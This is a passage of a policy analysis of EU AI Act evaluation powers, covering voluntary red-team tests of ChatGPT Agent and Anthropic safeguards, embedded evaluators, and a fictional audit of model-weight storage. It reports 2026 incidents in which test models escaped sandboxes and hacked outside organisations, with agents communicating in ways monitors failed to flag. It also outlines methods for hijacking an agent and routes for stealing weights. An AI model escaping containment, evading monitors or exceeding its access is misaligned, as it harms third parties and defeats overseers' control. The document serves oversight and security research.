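It is less clear whether the law covers companies that mainly sell access to their own models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Parliament and Council define a cloud service as one that gives customers on-demand administration of, and remote access to, a "scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources". A customer who sends questions to a model doesn't administer any computing resources, so the definition seems a poor fit. It fits better if the developer also lets customers run their own customised models on its machines. The law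 also covers research organisations, whose primary goal is applied research for commercial use. That describes a young laboratory without a product better than a company that sells subscriptions, and research organisations are normally in the lower tier of "important" entities. Each member state draws up its own list of covered organisations, so the answer could differ between countries.

Even where NIS2 applies, the power to order an audit belongs to national authorities, not the AI Office. These authorities may share confidential information with the Commission only when necessary to apply the directive. If a national audit has covered the systems that store a model, the simplest way for the Commission to get the report is to request it from the provider under Article 91 of the AI Act.

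## Voluntary testing by outsiders: ChatGPT Agent in 2025 and embedded evaluators in 2026

In July 2025 a US government team found a way to take over sessions of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for users. OpenAI had agreed to the test, and the team had no legal power to demand access.

The testers came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tested safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic in the same year, also by agreement. Both institutes got access that ordinary customers don't have. Neither company mentions the storage of model weights in its account of the work.

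### The attack on ChatGPT Agent

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped it understand the design. CAISI later attacked the released version and found two new vulnerabilities. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have used them to control the computer the agent was working on during a session and to impersonate the customer on other websites they had logged into.

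CAISI at first thought the software flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. Its team then got past those protections by combining the flaws with an attack on the AI agent itself. The complete attack worked about half the time, which is enough for an attacker who can keep trying. OpenAI doesn't give the number of attempts, so the success rate is only a rough figure. CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

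CAISI's first impression is a good argument for penetration testing. A reviewer who only listed the flaws and the protections around them would probably have reported two harmless bugs, and it took an attack to show that they were not harmless.

### The tests of safeguards

AISI instead tested whether people could get around OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The work began in May 2025 and continued through the release of GPT-5 in August. OpenAI supplied prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, internal policies, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some protections, including the system that bans suspicious accounts, so testers could examine one layer at a time.

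The two teams met roughly once a week. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded by changing software, correcting how it enforced its policies, or retraining its filters. Some of the flaws were errors in product settings that let harmful content through without triggering moderation. OpenAI reports that, in AISI's view, the safeguards became substantially stronger, but it gives no overall success rate or repair time for this work.

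CAISI and AISI both tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect attempts to get around a model's safety rules. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers received models with levels of protection ranging from none to full, documents on the safeguards' design, a record of known weaknesses, and the filters' scores in real time. They found several ways to disguise harmful requests or mislead the filters. Anthropic patched some of these, and in one case it restructured the safeguards because a patch would have fixed only that exploit. It did not publish an overall success rate or repair times.

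### The distance from a test of weight storage

CAISI's attack put a customer's session and accounts at risk, not the internal storage where a developer keeps its model weights. OpenAI does not describe any route from the hijacked session into its own network.

Repair times would probably differ too. OpenAI took a day to fix a flaw in its own product. If far more accounts can read the weights than policy allows, removing the extra access safely could take months, because engineers and automated jobs may depend on it.

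The Commission could probably order tests like AISI's even on the narrow reading of Article 92. It might struggle to order one like CAISI's, even though OpenAI accepted that test voluntarily and it didn't involve the weights. CAISI tested a finished product, which the Act treats as an AI system and not as a model, and part of the problem lay in conventional software. A provider could argue that an evaluation of the *model* doesn't cover such flaws.

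### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) tries to describe more exactly how much access an evaluator has by treating access to the model, information about it, and time separately. It combines these into three levels and matches them to the Code of Practice's standards for "appropriate" access.

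| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send inputs and read outputs, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Also see some internal signals and train the model further on the evaluator's own data | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | View and change the model's internal states, with full control over further training | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

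By this measure, much of the access OpenAI gave AISI was still the shallowest kind, because removing a model's guardrails or disabling a filter doesn't reveal the model's internals. Anthropic gave slightly deeper access by showing the filters' scores.

The scale measures evaluators' access to a model and has no level for access to the servers around it. An evaluator with AL3 access could know nothing about who can download the weights. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving deep access through an API so that the weights stay on the developer's servers. The item in their lists closest to security is "employee access provisions", an example of the internal safety measures a developer might disclose at the most generous level. Even then, the evaluator would see the rules on access but couldn't compare them with the actual permissions.

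Outside evaluators also often have little time. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only a week. By comparison, the attack phase of a threat-led test on a bank lasts at least twelve weeks.

### Evaluators inside the developers

In September 2026, after a summer of incidents involving AI agents, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, both companies joined Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI in a White House document that included a promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

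In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and other specialists argued that evaluators with employee-like access should have the same systems, data, tools and physical spaces as senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments. That would bring an outsider much closer to where the model's weights are stored than an API does, but even a senior risk assessor may not be allowed to see the storage permissions.

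OpenAI then named the subjects it wanted assessors to cover. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* lists the safety arguments for training and deploying a model, critical safeguards, dangerous capabilities, and serious incidents of misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. The dangerous capabilities include cybersecurity, where the concern is that a model could attack other people's systems. Protection of OpenAI's own weights is not listed separately, although "critical safeguards" might include it.

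The first agreements followed in October and November. The table draws on Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, in which the blogger thezvi quotes Apollo Research's terms. METR, Transluce and Apollo Research all evaluate AI models for safety risks.

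| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Six people with roughly the access of Anthropic's risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question publicly |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against the developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
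| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected evaluations | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

METR will also examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. The published subjects of all these arrangements are the behaviour of models or the company's efforts to control it. METR's work at Anthropic is the most likely to touch on weight security, because "practices" is a broad word and the evaluators can talk to staff. They might learn a good deal about how Anthropic protects its weights, even without trying to steal them.

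The prospects are poorer at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of "security risks". A diagram of the weight storage is an obvious candidate for withholding. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's, and thezvi concluded that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge.

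Weight security and misalignment overlap in one place, because the Code of Practice counts a model that copies out its own weights as an insider threat. An evaluator studying whether a model could escape its developer's control therefore has a reason to examine what the model can reach from inside the network.

METR had also asked developers for "codebase and infrastructure access". Mother Jones reports that METR meant access like that of an employee studying similar questions, including training code and simulation tools. Evaluators evidently use "infrastructure access" to mean access to the equipment they need to run experiments. The Commission's regulation has a similar infrastructure item, and this usage fits the modest reading of that item better than the idea that it covers testing the servers' defences.

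### The AI Office's workshop

On 27 November 2026 the AI Office invited experts to an online workshop, planned for January 2027, on embedded evaluations. The European Commission's *Call for participants* describes these as giving qualified outsiders employee-like access to a provider's "internal models, systems, staff and documentation" over an extended period so they can assess systemic risks.

The focus areas are the evaluators' qualifications, their access, and their right to publish. None explicitly includes cybersecurity, weight storage or hosting infrastructure. Examples of access are internal-only models, training data, logs of internal use, monitoring systems, incident records, and advance notice of new training methods. These would mainly help in studying how a model behaves, although monitoring systems and incident records could also contain evidence of attempted theft.

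Security could still be included, because the Commission describes the list as non-exhaustive and plans to discuss which systemic risks suit this kind of evaluation. The definition refers to internal "systems", which is broad enough to cover weight storage. But someone would probably have to propose it. The Commission gives applicants two examples, the AI Evaluator Forum's letter and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and the latter concerns models that covertly subvert their developers.

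One of the Commission's questions is how the parties could widen the scope of an assessment once it has begun, and how they could resolve disputes about this. This would matter a great deal in a security test, because a tester who starts with an ordinary employee's account may discover an unexpected route to the weights and need to know whether to follow it or stop and ask.

### What consent adds, and what it leaves out

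The most obvious benefit of consent is that CAISI could attack ChatGPT Agent without anyone having to decide whether a power to "evaluate" includes a power to break in. The two sides can also agree on precautions beforehand. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts that expire, access limited to what the evaluator's role requires, and audit trails of what evaluators did on the servers. Under its own regulation, by contrast, the Commission can have logging disabled.

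A developer's staff can save testers weeks if they want the test to succeed. OpenAI built special configurations in response to AISI's results, and Anthropic was in daily contact with the institutes during critical phases. The Commission can order a developer to give access to a system, but it can hardly make an engineer volunteer that, say, the backup servers are the weak point. Its experts would more likely get careful answers checked by a lawyer, since a bad result could lead to a fine.

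Voluntary arrangements don't guarantee candour, however. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI had also recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration, and thezvi thought this might discourage others from talking. At Anthropic, by contrast, management is encouraging staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

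Quick repair is an advantage of voluntary testing, but a smaller one than the single-business-day fix suggests. A provider under investigation also has strong reason to fix a serious vulnerability at once, and nothing in Article 92 stops the Commission's experts from reporting it before they finish. An investigation does make it harder to repeat the cycle of attack, repair and new attack that AISI went through with OpenAI, because each repair changes what the Commission is assessing for compliance.

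In return, the developer keeps control over what outsiders test. OpenAI and METR agreed on a narrower assessment than METR had proposed, and Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. A developer that suspects its weight storage is badly protected can invite outsiders to test something else. UA.News reports that Anthropic compared METR's position to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. The comparison is fair with respect to access, though a bank doesn't choose its inspectors.

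A bank also can't refuse to have its examiners back. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that evaluators who hope for future access have a reason to go easy on a company now, and that the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard can't remove this pressure. The paper's example is hypothetical, but the incentive is clear. Experts appointed under Article 92 depend on the Commission for that work, so the pressure on them should be weaker, though some may want work from developers later.

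Several civil-society groups and researchers also complained in an open letter to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They argued that the EU should build the capacity to verify those declarations. Their examples were computing use and evaluation results, but the argument applies at least as well to security, where a voluntary test can leave the most important claim unchecked.

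A developer can also withhold the right to publish. The public knows the success rate of CAISI's attack because OpenAI chose to reveal it. AISI's short statement, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, refers readers to the two companies' posts for the details, as does NIST. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors also include time to fix problems before findings are published. That is reasonable for a security flaw, since publishing it before the repair would help attackers.

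An order wouldn't necessarily give the public more information, because Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The bigger difference for security is who sees the full report. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and its published terms don't provide for sharing them with regulators. If the Commission wanted those findings, it would have to request them from OpenAI under Article 91.

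## The 2026 test-environment incidents and the Commission's first requests

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had got into other organisations' systems. Developers normally run such tests in a sandbox, a set of machines meant to keep the model from reaching anything outside. The incidents matter for Article 92 because testing whether a sandbox holds a model means testing both the model and the infrastructure.

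### The incidents and the outside reviews

According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI announced on 21 July that models it was testing had left their sandbox and compromised part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data sets. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion the week before without knowing which model had caused it. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports that more than 700 agents (copies of a model that work through a task on their own) took part.

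Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests. According to CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems*, both developers had told the Commission before going public, and an official left open whether the Commission would follow up "more formally".

METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of AI models, published reviews of the OpenAI case on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. METR counted over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and described how they reasoned and worked together, so OpenAI must have let it see many of the agents' records. Such records can show what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI's current sandbox would contain the same models.

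Written descriptions of monitoring may be just as incomplete. OpenAI's team noticed unusual communications between agents as early as May and let training continue, according to *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal analysis on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that a monitor able to spot bad behaviour in one agent's record may not give anyone a useful alarm when there are millions of records.

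### A test of the model and of the infrastructure

The Commission counts loss of control among the large-scale risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Recital 110 of the Act supports this by mentioning problems of control and models that make copies of themselves. If escaping a developer's control is a systemic risk, Article 92(1)(b) lets the Commission evaluate whether a particular model would do so.

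To test whether a model will try to escape, evaluators need to run it in a contained environment. Suppose they use the provider's own sandbox, set a task that would be much easier with internet access, and place a harmless dummy server outside. If the model never tries to leave, they learn something about its behaviour. If it tries and fails, they learn that the sandbox can stop it. If it reaches the dummy server, the provider has a problem with both the model and the sandbox. The evaluation therefore tests the provider's infrastructure, even though the evaluators only use the model.

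This argument for testing infrastructure is stronger than most others available under Article 92. It rests on point (b), so the insufficiency condition doesn't apply. It also shows the link to advanced capabilities that a systemic risk requires, since a sandbox that has contained ordinary software for years may fail because the model inside is unusually good at escaping. And the evaluators reach the model through the infrastructure, which is how Article 92(3) describes access.

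A provider could reply that the evaluators should use an API and build their own sandbox. The evaluators could then study whether the model tries to escape, but not whether the provider's sandbox would stop it, which matters because the developers' own arrangements failed in July.

Even if this argument is right, point (b) covers only systemic risks "at Union level", and the Act doesn't specify how much damage in Europe an escape would have to threaten. The infrastructure also matters only to the extent that it keeps the model contained. Evaluators could examine the sandbox's outside connections, the passwords the model could reach and the alarms, but would have no obvious reason to examine unrelated systems such as payroll.

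The Commission also could not turn this into a general power to attack by having a model carry out the attack. If its experts instructed a model to break into the provider's storage, a court would probably treat that as a penetration test, with the model as the tool. It would also be risky in practice, since the incidents themselves happened during tests. A cautious evaluator would use an isolated copy of the sandbox and then have to check separately that the real one had the same settings.

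### Containment and theft

A model's commands run in the sandbox, but its weights are on the servers that compute its answers, so a model that leaves its sandbox doesn't normally take its weights with it. In the reported incidents, the models gained access to other organisations' systems, which is serious but different from someone copying the weights of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The defences also differ. Engineers contain a model by restricting outgoing connections and keeping useful passwords out of its reach, while preventing theft of the weights involves securing employees' accounts, backups and the data centre's doors, and guarding against stolen laptops. A provider with an excellent sandbox could still keep a backup of the weights on a server that any contractor can read, and a leaky sandbox might have no connection to the weight storage.

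The problems of loss of control and model theft overlap when a model could reach its own weights, which the Code of Practice treats as an insider threat. Evaluators investigating loss of control would have good reason to check for a route from the sandbox to the servers that hold the weights, and a human intruder might be able to use any such route too. But this argument wouldn't justify examining every other route a thief might take. For those, the Commission would have to rely on the security duty under point (a), or argue that theft of the model is itself a systemic risk.

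### Tests of unreleased models

The Act's exemption for pre-market testing, in Article 2(8), is a more basic difficulty. By September, lawmakers and legal experts were debating whether the exemption covers a model that escapes a supposedly contained test and affects real systems, according to MLex (2026).

The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary test of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment. An unplanned escape fits that definition poorly, so the exclusion may not apply. Judges might still hesitate to let a developer rely on an exemption for laboratory work after that work has damaged someone else's servers.

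Küsters thinks the Hugging Face case probably falls outside the Act's duty to report incidents, because the Act exempts work done before a model is placed on the market. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, points out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, is a released product available in Europe, so OpenAI must secure it and report serious incidents. Both may be partly right. The exemption is hard to apply to tests run on a model after its release, even if an unreleased model was running in the same sandbox.

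According to ECO, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that the two companies had reported incidents to the AI Office. This doesn't settle the legal question, because a careful company may report an incident without accepting that it has to. The Commission would have the strongest legal basis for a first containment test if it chose a model already on sale.

### The requests of 24 August

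Sources disagree about when the Commission sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August 2026, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The later date can't be right, because two reports from 26 August describe the requests as already sent. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quoted Virkkunen on requests that had gone out that week, and Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that the Commission had sent them to more than 30 companies. Mätzler is also well placed to know the date, as a lawyer who represents model providers in dealings with the AI Office. The 29 August date may come from a later confirmation by Virkkunen, which 虎嗅网 dates to that day.

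Most of the companies seem to have received questions about copyright and training data. The security questions went to developers of the most advanced models, though not to all of them, because the Commission was already in close dialogue with some. Virkkunen did not name any recipients at first. On 9 October she confirmed that the Commission had approached companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

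Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know whether developers had good cybersecurity and physical protection for their models, mainly to stop humans or AI from stealing them. Mondaq describes the subject as protection against physical, human and AI-related risks. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Commission therefore treated both theft and containment as security matters, which makes sense for a questionnaire but doesn't decide what an evaluation may cover.

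The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The answers could help the Commission judge whether a provider's own security reviews are good enough to make an evaluation unnecessary.

The Commission can evaluate a model for compliance only if the answers to its formal requests are insufficient, and the August requests started that process. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, and the AI Office had judged them insufficient, according to Constantin's summary of a Euronews report. A gap in those voluntary documents could justify a formal request, but not an evaluation. If a company received only copyright questions, the Commission would have to send it a new request before evaluating its security on this ground.

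The documents were titled "Simple request for information", so a provider that had answered briefly might also argue that the Commission should send a stricter request before calling the information insufficient. Mondaq explains that under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request but may be fined for a misleading reply. Euractiv describes a similar sequence for models, in which the Commission follows an unanswered request with another and can then fine the company for not answering. The provider's argument is weak if the first request was clear, since Article 92 doesn't require the Commission to try every form of request.

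### The questions of 6 November

All the companies answered the August requests, and by early November the AI Office was analysing the replies. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices. Uuk notes that it also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

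The question about Europe could help the Commission under point (b), which requires a systemic risk at EU level. The question about changed practices is more useful under point (a). If a company claimed to have rebuilt its sandbox but supplied no evidence, the Commission could cite the missing evidence as a specific gap.

Virkkunen told reporters that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked a complete picture, and that it had learned of some cases from the press. Her remarks were not yet a finding that the information was insufficient, because she was talking about incident reports, not the replies to the August requests. By asking again, the Commission also suggested that it still expected answers to fill the gap. A compliance evaluation on the same subject would have been easy to challenge until the companies had time to reply.

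She also remarked that companies sometimes seem not to know what their own agents are doing. If that is true of OpenAI or Anthropic, the case for an evaluation is much stronger, because asking the company more questions wouldn't help. But the missing information would be about containment and monitoring. She did not suggest that the replies about theft were inadequate, and an evaluation based on poor answers about escaped agents should not become a general search of the systems that store the model weights.

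### Access to models and the Commission's own test environments

Before its powers took effect, the Commission had to negotiate for access to particular models. In May, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said OpenAI was "proactively offering" access, but he would not speculate about whether Anthropic would provide it, KFGO reported. The disagreement was over Claude Mythos, whose hacking abilities worried officials. Anthropic also declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Regnier promised that the Commission would obtain access to Mythos "if needed" once its powers began in August, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals.

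Agence Europe reported that Anthropic later offered ENISA access to Mythos, so the dispute seems to have eased. The dispute was about officials using a powerful model to understand what it could do, and was not reported to involve inspections of Anthropic's servers. The Commission is not known to have used Article 92 to demand access to the model since August.

The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to the German trade site etailment, which summarises a report by Heise. The Commission did not say which models it would test. It may need outside help, since it says an earlier tender for technical assistance included a part on evaluating the safety and security of AI agents.

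In such an environment, the Commission could study whether a model tries to escape and how good it is at escaping. It would then depend less on what providers tell it about their models, but it wouldn't learn whether a provider's sandbox works or who can read the weights. Having its own environment might even weaken the Commission's case for access to a provider's infrastructure, because it couldn't easily claim to need the provider's machines for experiments it can run on its own. It would have to explain that it wanted to examine the provider's defences, and it is unclear whether Article 92 allows access for that purpose.

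The insufficiency condition would still apply to a compliance evaluation in the Commission's own environment, because the condition depends on the evaluation's purpose, not its location. But the results might help the Commission meet the condition later. If a model escaped from a sandbox built to the provider's description, the Commission would have good reason to doubt the provider's assurances about the original sandbox.

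The Commission's test environments will also need strong security. On 22 October, the Commission detected an attack on its systems by hackers using AI tools, and some applications were still offline four weeks later, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *EU xác nhận bị tấn công mạng bằng trí tuệ nhân tạo*. The Commission found no evidence of a breach affecting its staff as a whole, its spokesperson said in Știrile ProTV's *Atacurile cibernetice se înmulțesc la nivel global*. The test environments may run on separate systems, so the attack is poor evidence about their security. A provider could still cite it when asking to keep its weights on its own servers and let the Commission connect from outside.

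### The state of enforcement in early December 2026

The Commission is not publicly known to have made an access decision, appointed an independent expert or opened a formal proceeding under these powers. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as "investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic, which is fair in the everyday sense of the word. When reporters in Lisbon asked Virkkunen in November what might come next, she said that requests for information always come first and that it was also possible to open investigations. Later that month, the civil-society groups that wrote to EU leaders were still urging the Commission to move from requests to evaluations.

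Some of the preparations do not mark the start of an evaluation, although they could be mistaken for it. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, but advising the office is different from evaluating a particular model on the Commission's behalf. The European Commission also convened its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents. No qualified alert (the panel's formal warning) from that meeting is publicly known.

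The Commission could have acted without announcing it. Mondaq expects the AI Office to publicise its measures only in some cases, and a provider would have little reason to disclose that it had received an access decision.

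## A worked example: ordering a test of weight storage

No access decision is publicly known, so this example applies the real rules to a fictional company, Tarn, with invented facts, dates and numbers. Tarn is based in California, had a worldwide turnover of €20 billion last year, and sells a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk in the EU. It owns no data centres and keeps the master copies of its weights in storage rented from an American cloud company, on servers in Virginia. The AI Office wants to know whether Tarn protects those files adequately, as Article 55(1)(d) requires.

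### Getting to an access decision

On 11 January 2027 the AI Office sends Tarn a request for information. The Office asks for a list of every person and program that can read the weights, and for any report by outside testers. Tarn has four weeks to reply.

Tarn answers on time. Its policy lets 20 employees read the weights, but the attached permission list contains 400 accounts. Most belong to automated jobs, and about 90 are accounts that nobody at Tarn can explain. The outside test report is favourable, but the test did not cover the weight storage. In reply to a second, narrower request, Tarn promises to tidy up the accounts but sends no new list.

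The Commission has a very strong case that the information is insufficient. The gap is specific, Tarn has had two chances to fill it, and a third letter would go to people who have just shown that they don't know the answer. If Tarn had sent a fresh list of 20 accounts and a record of the deletions, the AI Office would probably have had to stop or find another gap.

In March the AI Office consults the Board, as Article 92 requires. The Act sets no form or deadline for this, and the Board has no veto, but EU judges can annul a decision if the authority skipped a compulsory consultation. Secrecy is a concern because a paper for the Board goes to representatives of 27 governments, and this one concerns an unrepaired weakness in the protection of a valuable model. The AI Office can tell the Board that Tarn's answers contradict each other without naming the accounts or describing the storage.

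The AI Office also holds the optional structured dialogue. Tarn explains which parts of the storage it controls and which belong to the cloud company, so the AI Office can write a decision that covers only the parts Tarn controls.

Before adopting it, the Commission should hear Tarn. Article 94 of the Act, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, gives model providers the procedural rights that companies have under the EU's market surveillance regulation. Under *Article 18 Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019), an authority must state the exact grounds for any "measure, decision or order", explain the available remedies, and give the company at least 10 working days to be heard beforehand. It may skip the hearing only if the matter is too urgent to allow one.

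Tarn has the better argument that the Commission must hear it before requesting access, because Article 18 covers "any" decision and the implementing regulation calls the request for access a decision. A Commission lawyer might object that the request is only a step in an investigation, since in competition cases the Commission doesn't have to hear a company before it inspects. The hearing does the Commission little harm here. Ten working days is long enough for Tarn to delete several hundred accounts, which would improve security but make the case slightly harder to prove, so the AI Office asks Tarn to preserve a dated copy of the old permissions.

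The Commission adopts the decision on 3 May. Its main contents are:

- the legal basis, which is a compliance evaluation under Article 92(1)(a), and the reasons, which are the 400 accounts and the gap in the outside test;
- read-only access to the permissions, network settings and alarm rules of the weight storage, from 7 to 18 June;
- copies of the templates from which Tarn builds the storage (files that describe each server, account and permission so that software can set them up);
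- a ban on opening, copying or moving any weight file;
- the fine for failing to give access, and Tarn's right to go to court.

Tarn may ask for more time if it asks before the deadline and gives reasons. A product launch planned for the same fortnight might be a good enough reason. Under its implementing regulation, the European Commission must then consider whether the delay would harm the investigation.

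### Choosing the experts

The Commission normally finds independent experts through a public call for expressions of interest. It can use the call to build a standing list and later pick people from it without a new selection. It may also appoint members of its scientific panel directly or hire experts through an ordinary procurement procedure. For Tarn's case, a standing list would be ideal because it is quick and could include people who have broken into cloud systems professionally. If no suitable list exists by then, procurement could easily take longer than the test.

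The panel is the quickest source. It has 60 members, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026), and the European Commission sought candidates in fields including cybersecurity. A panel member with the right background could judge a list of permissions. A penetration test is harder to organise this way, because members serve in a personal capacity and may not delegate their responsibilities, according to SpringLex's *Article 10 Independence, impartiality and objectivity* (2025). A professor, for example, couldn't accept the appointment and pass the test to a security firm.

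Independence from "any provider" is the hardest requirement to meet. The definition of a provider on artificialintelligenceact.eu covers companies that develop AI systems as well as models, and companies that put a system into service under their own name. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring tool can therefore be a provider, and so can a security firm that sells an AI product for detecting intruders, as many now do. A strict reading would exclude much of the security industry and most of its customers' employees.

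The rules are slightly less strict than that. For panel members, the ban covers contracts that could affect their independence. For Article 92 experts, the Commission must "take into account" contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, along with shared ownership, management, staff or resources. A small job for a carmaker nine months ago needn't disqualify a tester, but a recent contract with one of Tarn's competitors should, if only because the tester might work there again and would know how to reach Tarn's weights.

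Earlier evaluations for the Commission count as well. The drafters probably wanted to avoid experts who depend on the Commission for their income. That is sensible, but counting this work discourages the Commission from reappointing the few people who have learned the job.

The AI Office is developing a system for scoring the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators, which it presented to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The system is meant for evaluators whom providers hire under Article 55 and the Code. The Commission could reuse the system's tests of financial and management independence for Article 92. But the 19 organisations were selected for experience in evaluating models, and a good score would be poor evidence that an evaluator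 can audit cloud storage.

For Tarn, the Commission appoints a panel member who studies the security of AI systems and hires two cloud specialists who used to work for a national cybersecurity agency. All three declare their interests and accept the duty of professional secrecy in Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Because they will learn where the weights are stored and how to reach them, they work on laptops that stay in Tarn's Dublin office and leave their notes there each evening.

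### The test and the report

The experts and Tarn then agree on rules of engagement, the document that defines what testers may do. For a configuration review, it can be short, covering which screens the experts may see, who sits beside them, and whom they call if they find something urgent.

It should also settle what counts as a result. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Lena, 2026) points out that providers choose what makes a safety evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing, mostly without having to disclose these choices. The same goes for the Commission's experts. If nobody defines success beforehand, they can keep looking until they find something, and in security testing they nearly always will. Here they agree to stop once they have explained every account or after ten working days, whichever comes first.

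The experts begin with the 400 accounts and find that 150 still work. Then they look for accounts that cannot read the weights but could gain permission. An administrator who can edit permissions can add himself to the list, and someone who can restore a backup can read the restored copy. This adds 60 accounts. The worst finding is a build server, a machine that automatically runs new code. Its account can read the weights, and 1,100 engineers can change the code it runs, so any of them could make it copy the weights.

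One alarm goes off if an account copies more than 50 gigabytes in an hour. The weights take up 1,000 gigabytes, so a thief who copies 40 gigabytes an hour would have them all in 25 hours without triggering it. Tarn replies that its analysts would notice the traffic in other ways, which may be true but can't be confirmed from a settings file.

The experts therefore propose a penetration test on a replica, built from Tarn's templates in an empty cloud account, with a file of random numbers in place of the weights. This is an odd thing to order under Article 92, which gives the Commission access to something that exists. A replica has to be built, and a replica that contains no model isn't really "infrastructure used for hosting" one. Tarn could agree to the test anyway. The Commission could also build the replica itself, since it has the templates, and have its experts attack it in a rented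 account. That would avoid most of the argument about consent, but the replica would lack any changes that Tarn's staff have made by hand.

Tarn agrees, mainly because it wants evidence that the build server is less dangerous than it looks. Four testers get an ordinary engineer's account and four weeks to obtain the dummy file. They succeed on the sixth day. Nobody is monitoring the replica, so the test doesn't show whether Tarn's analysts would have caught them.

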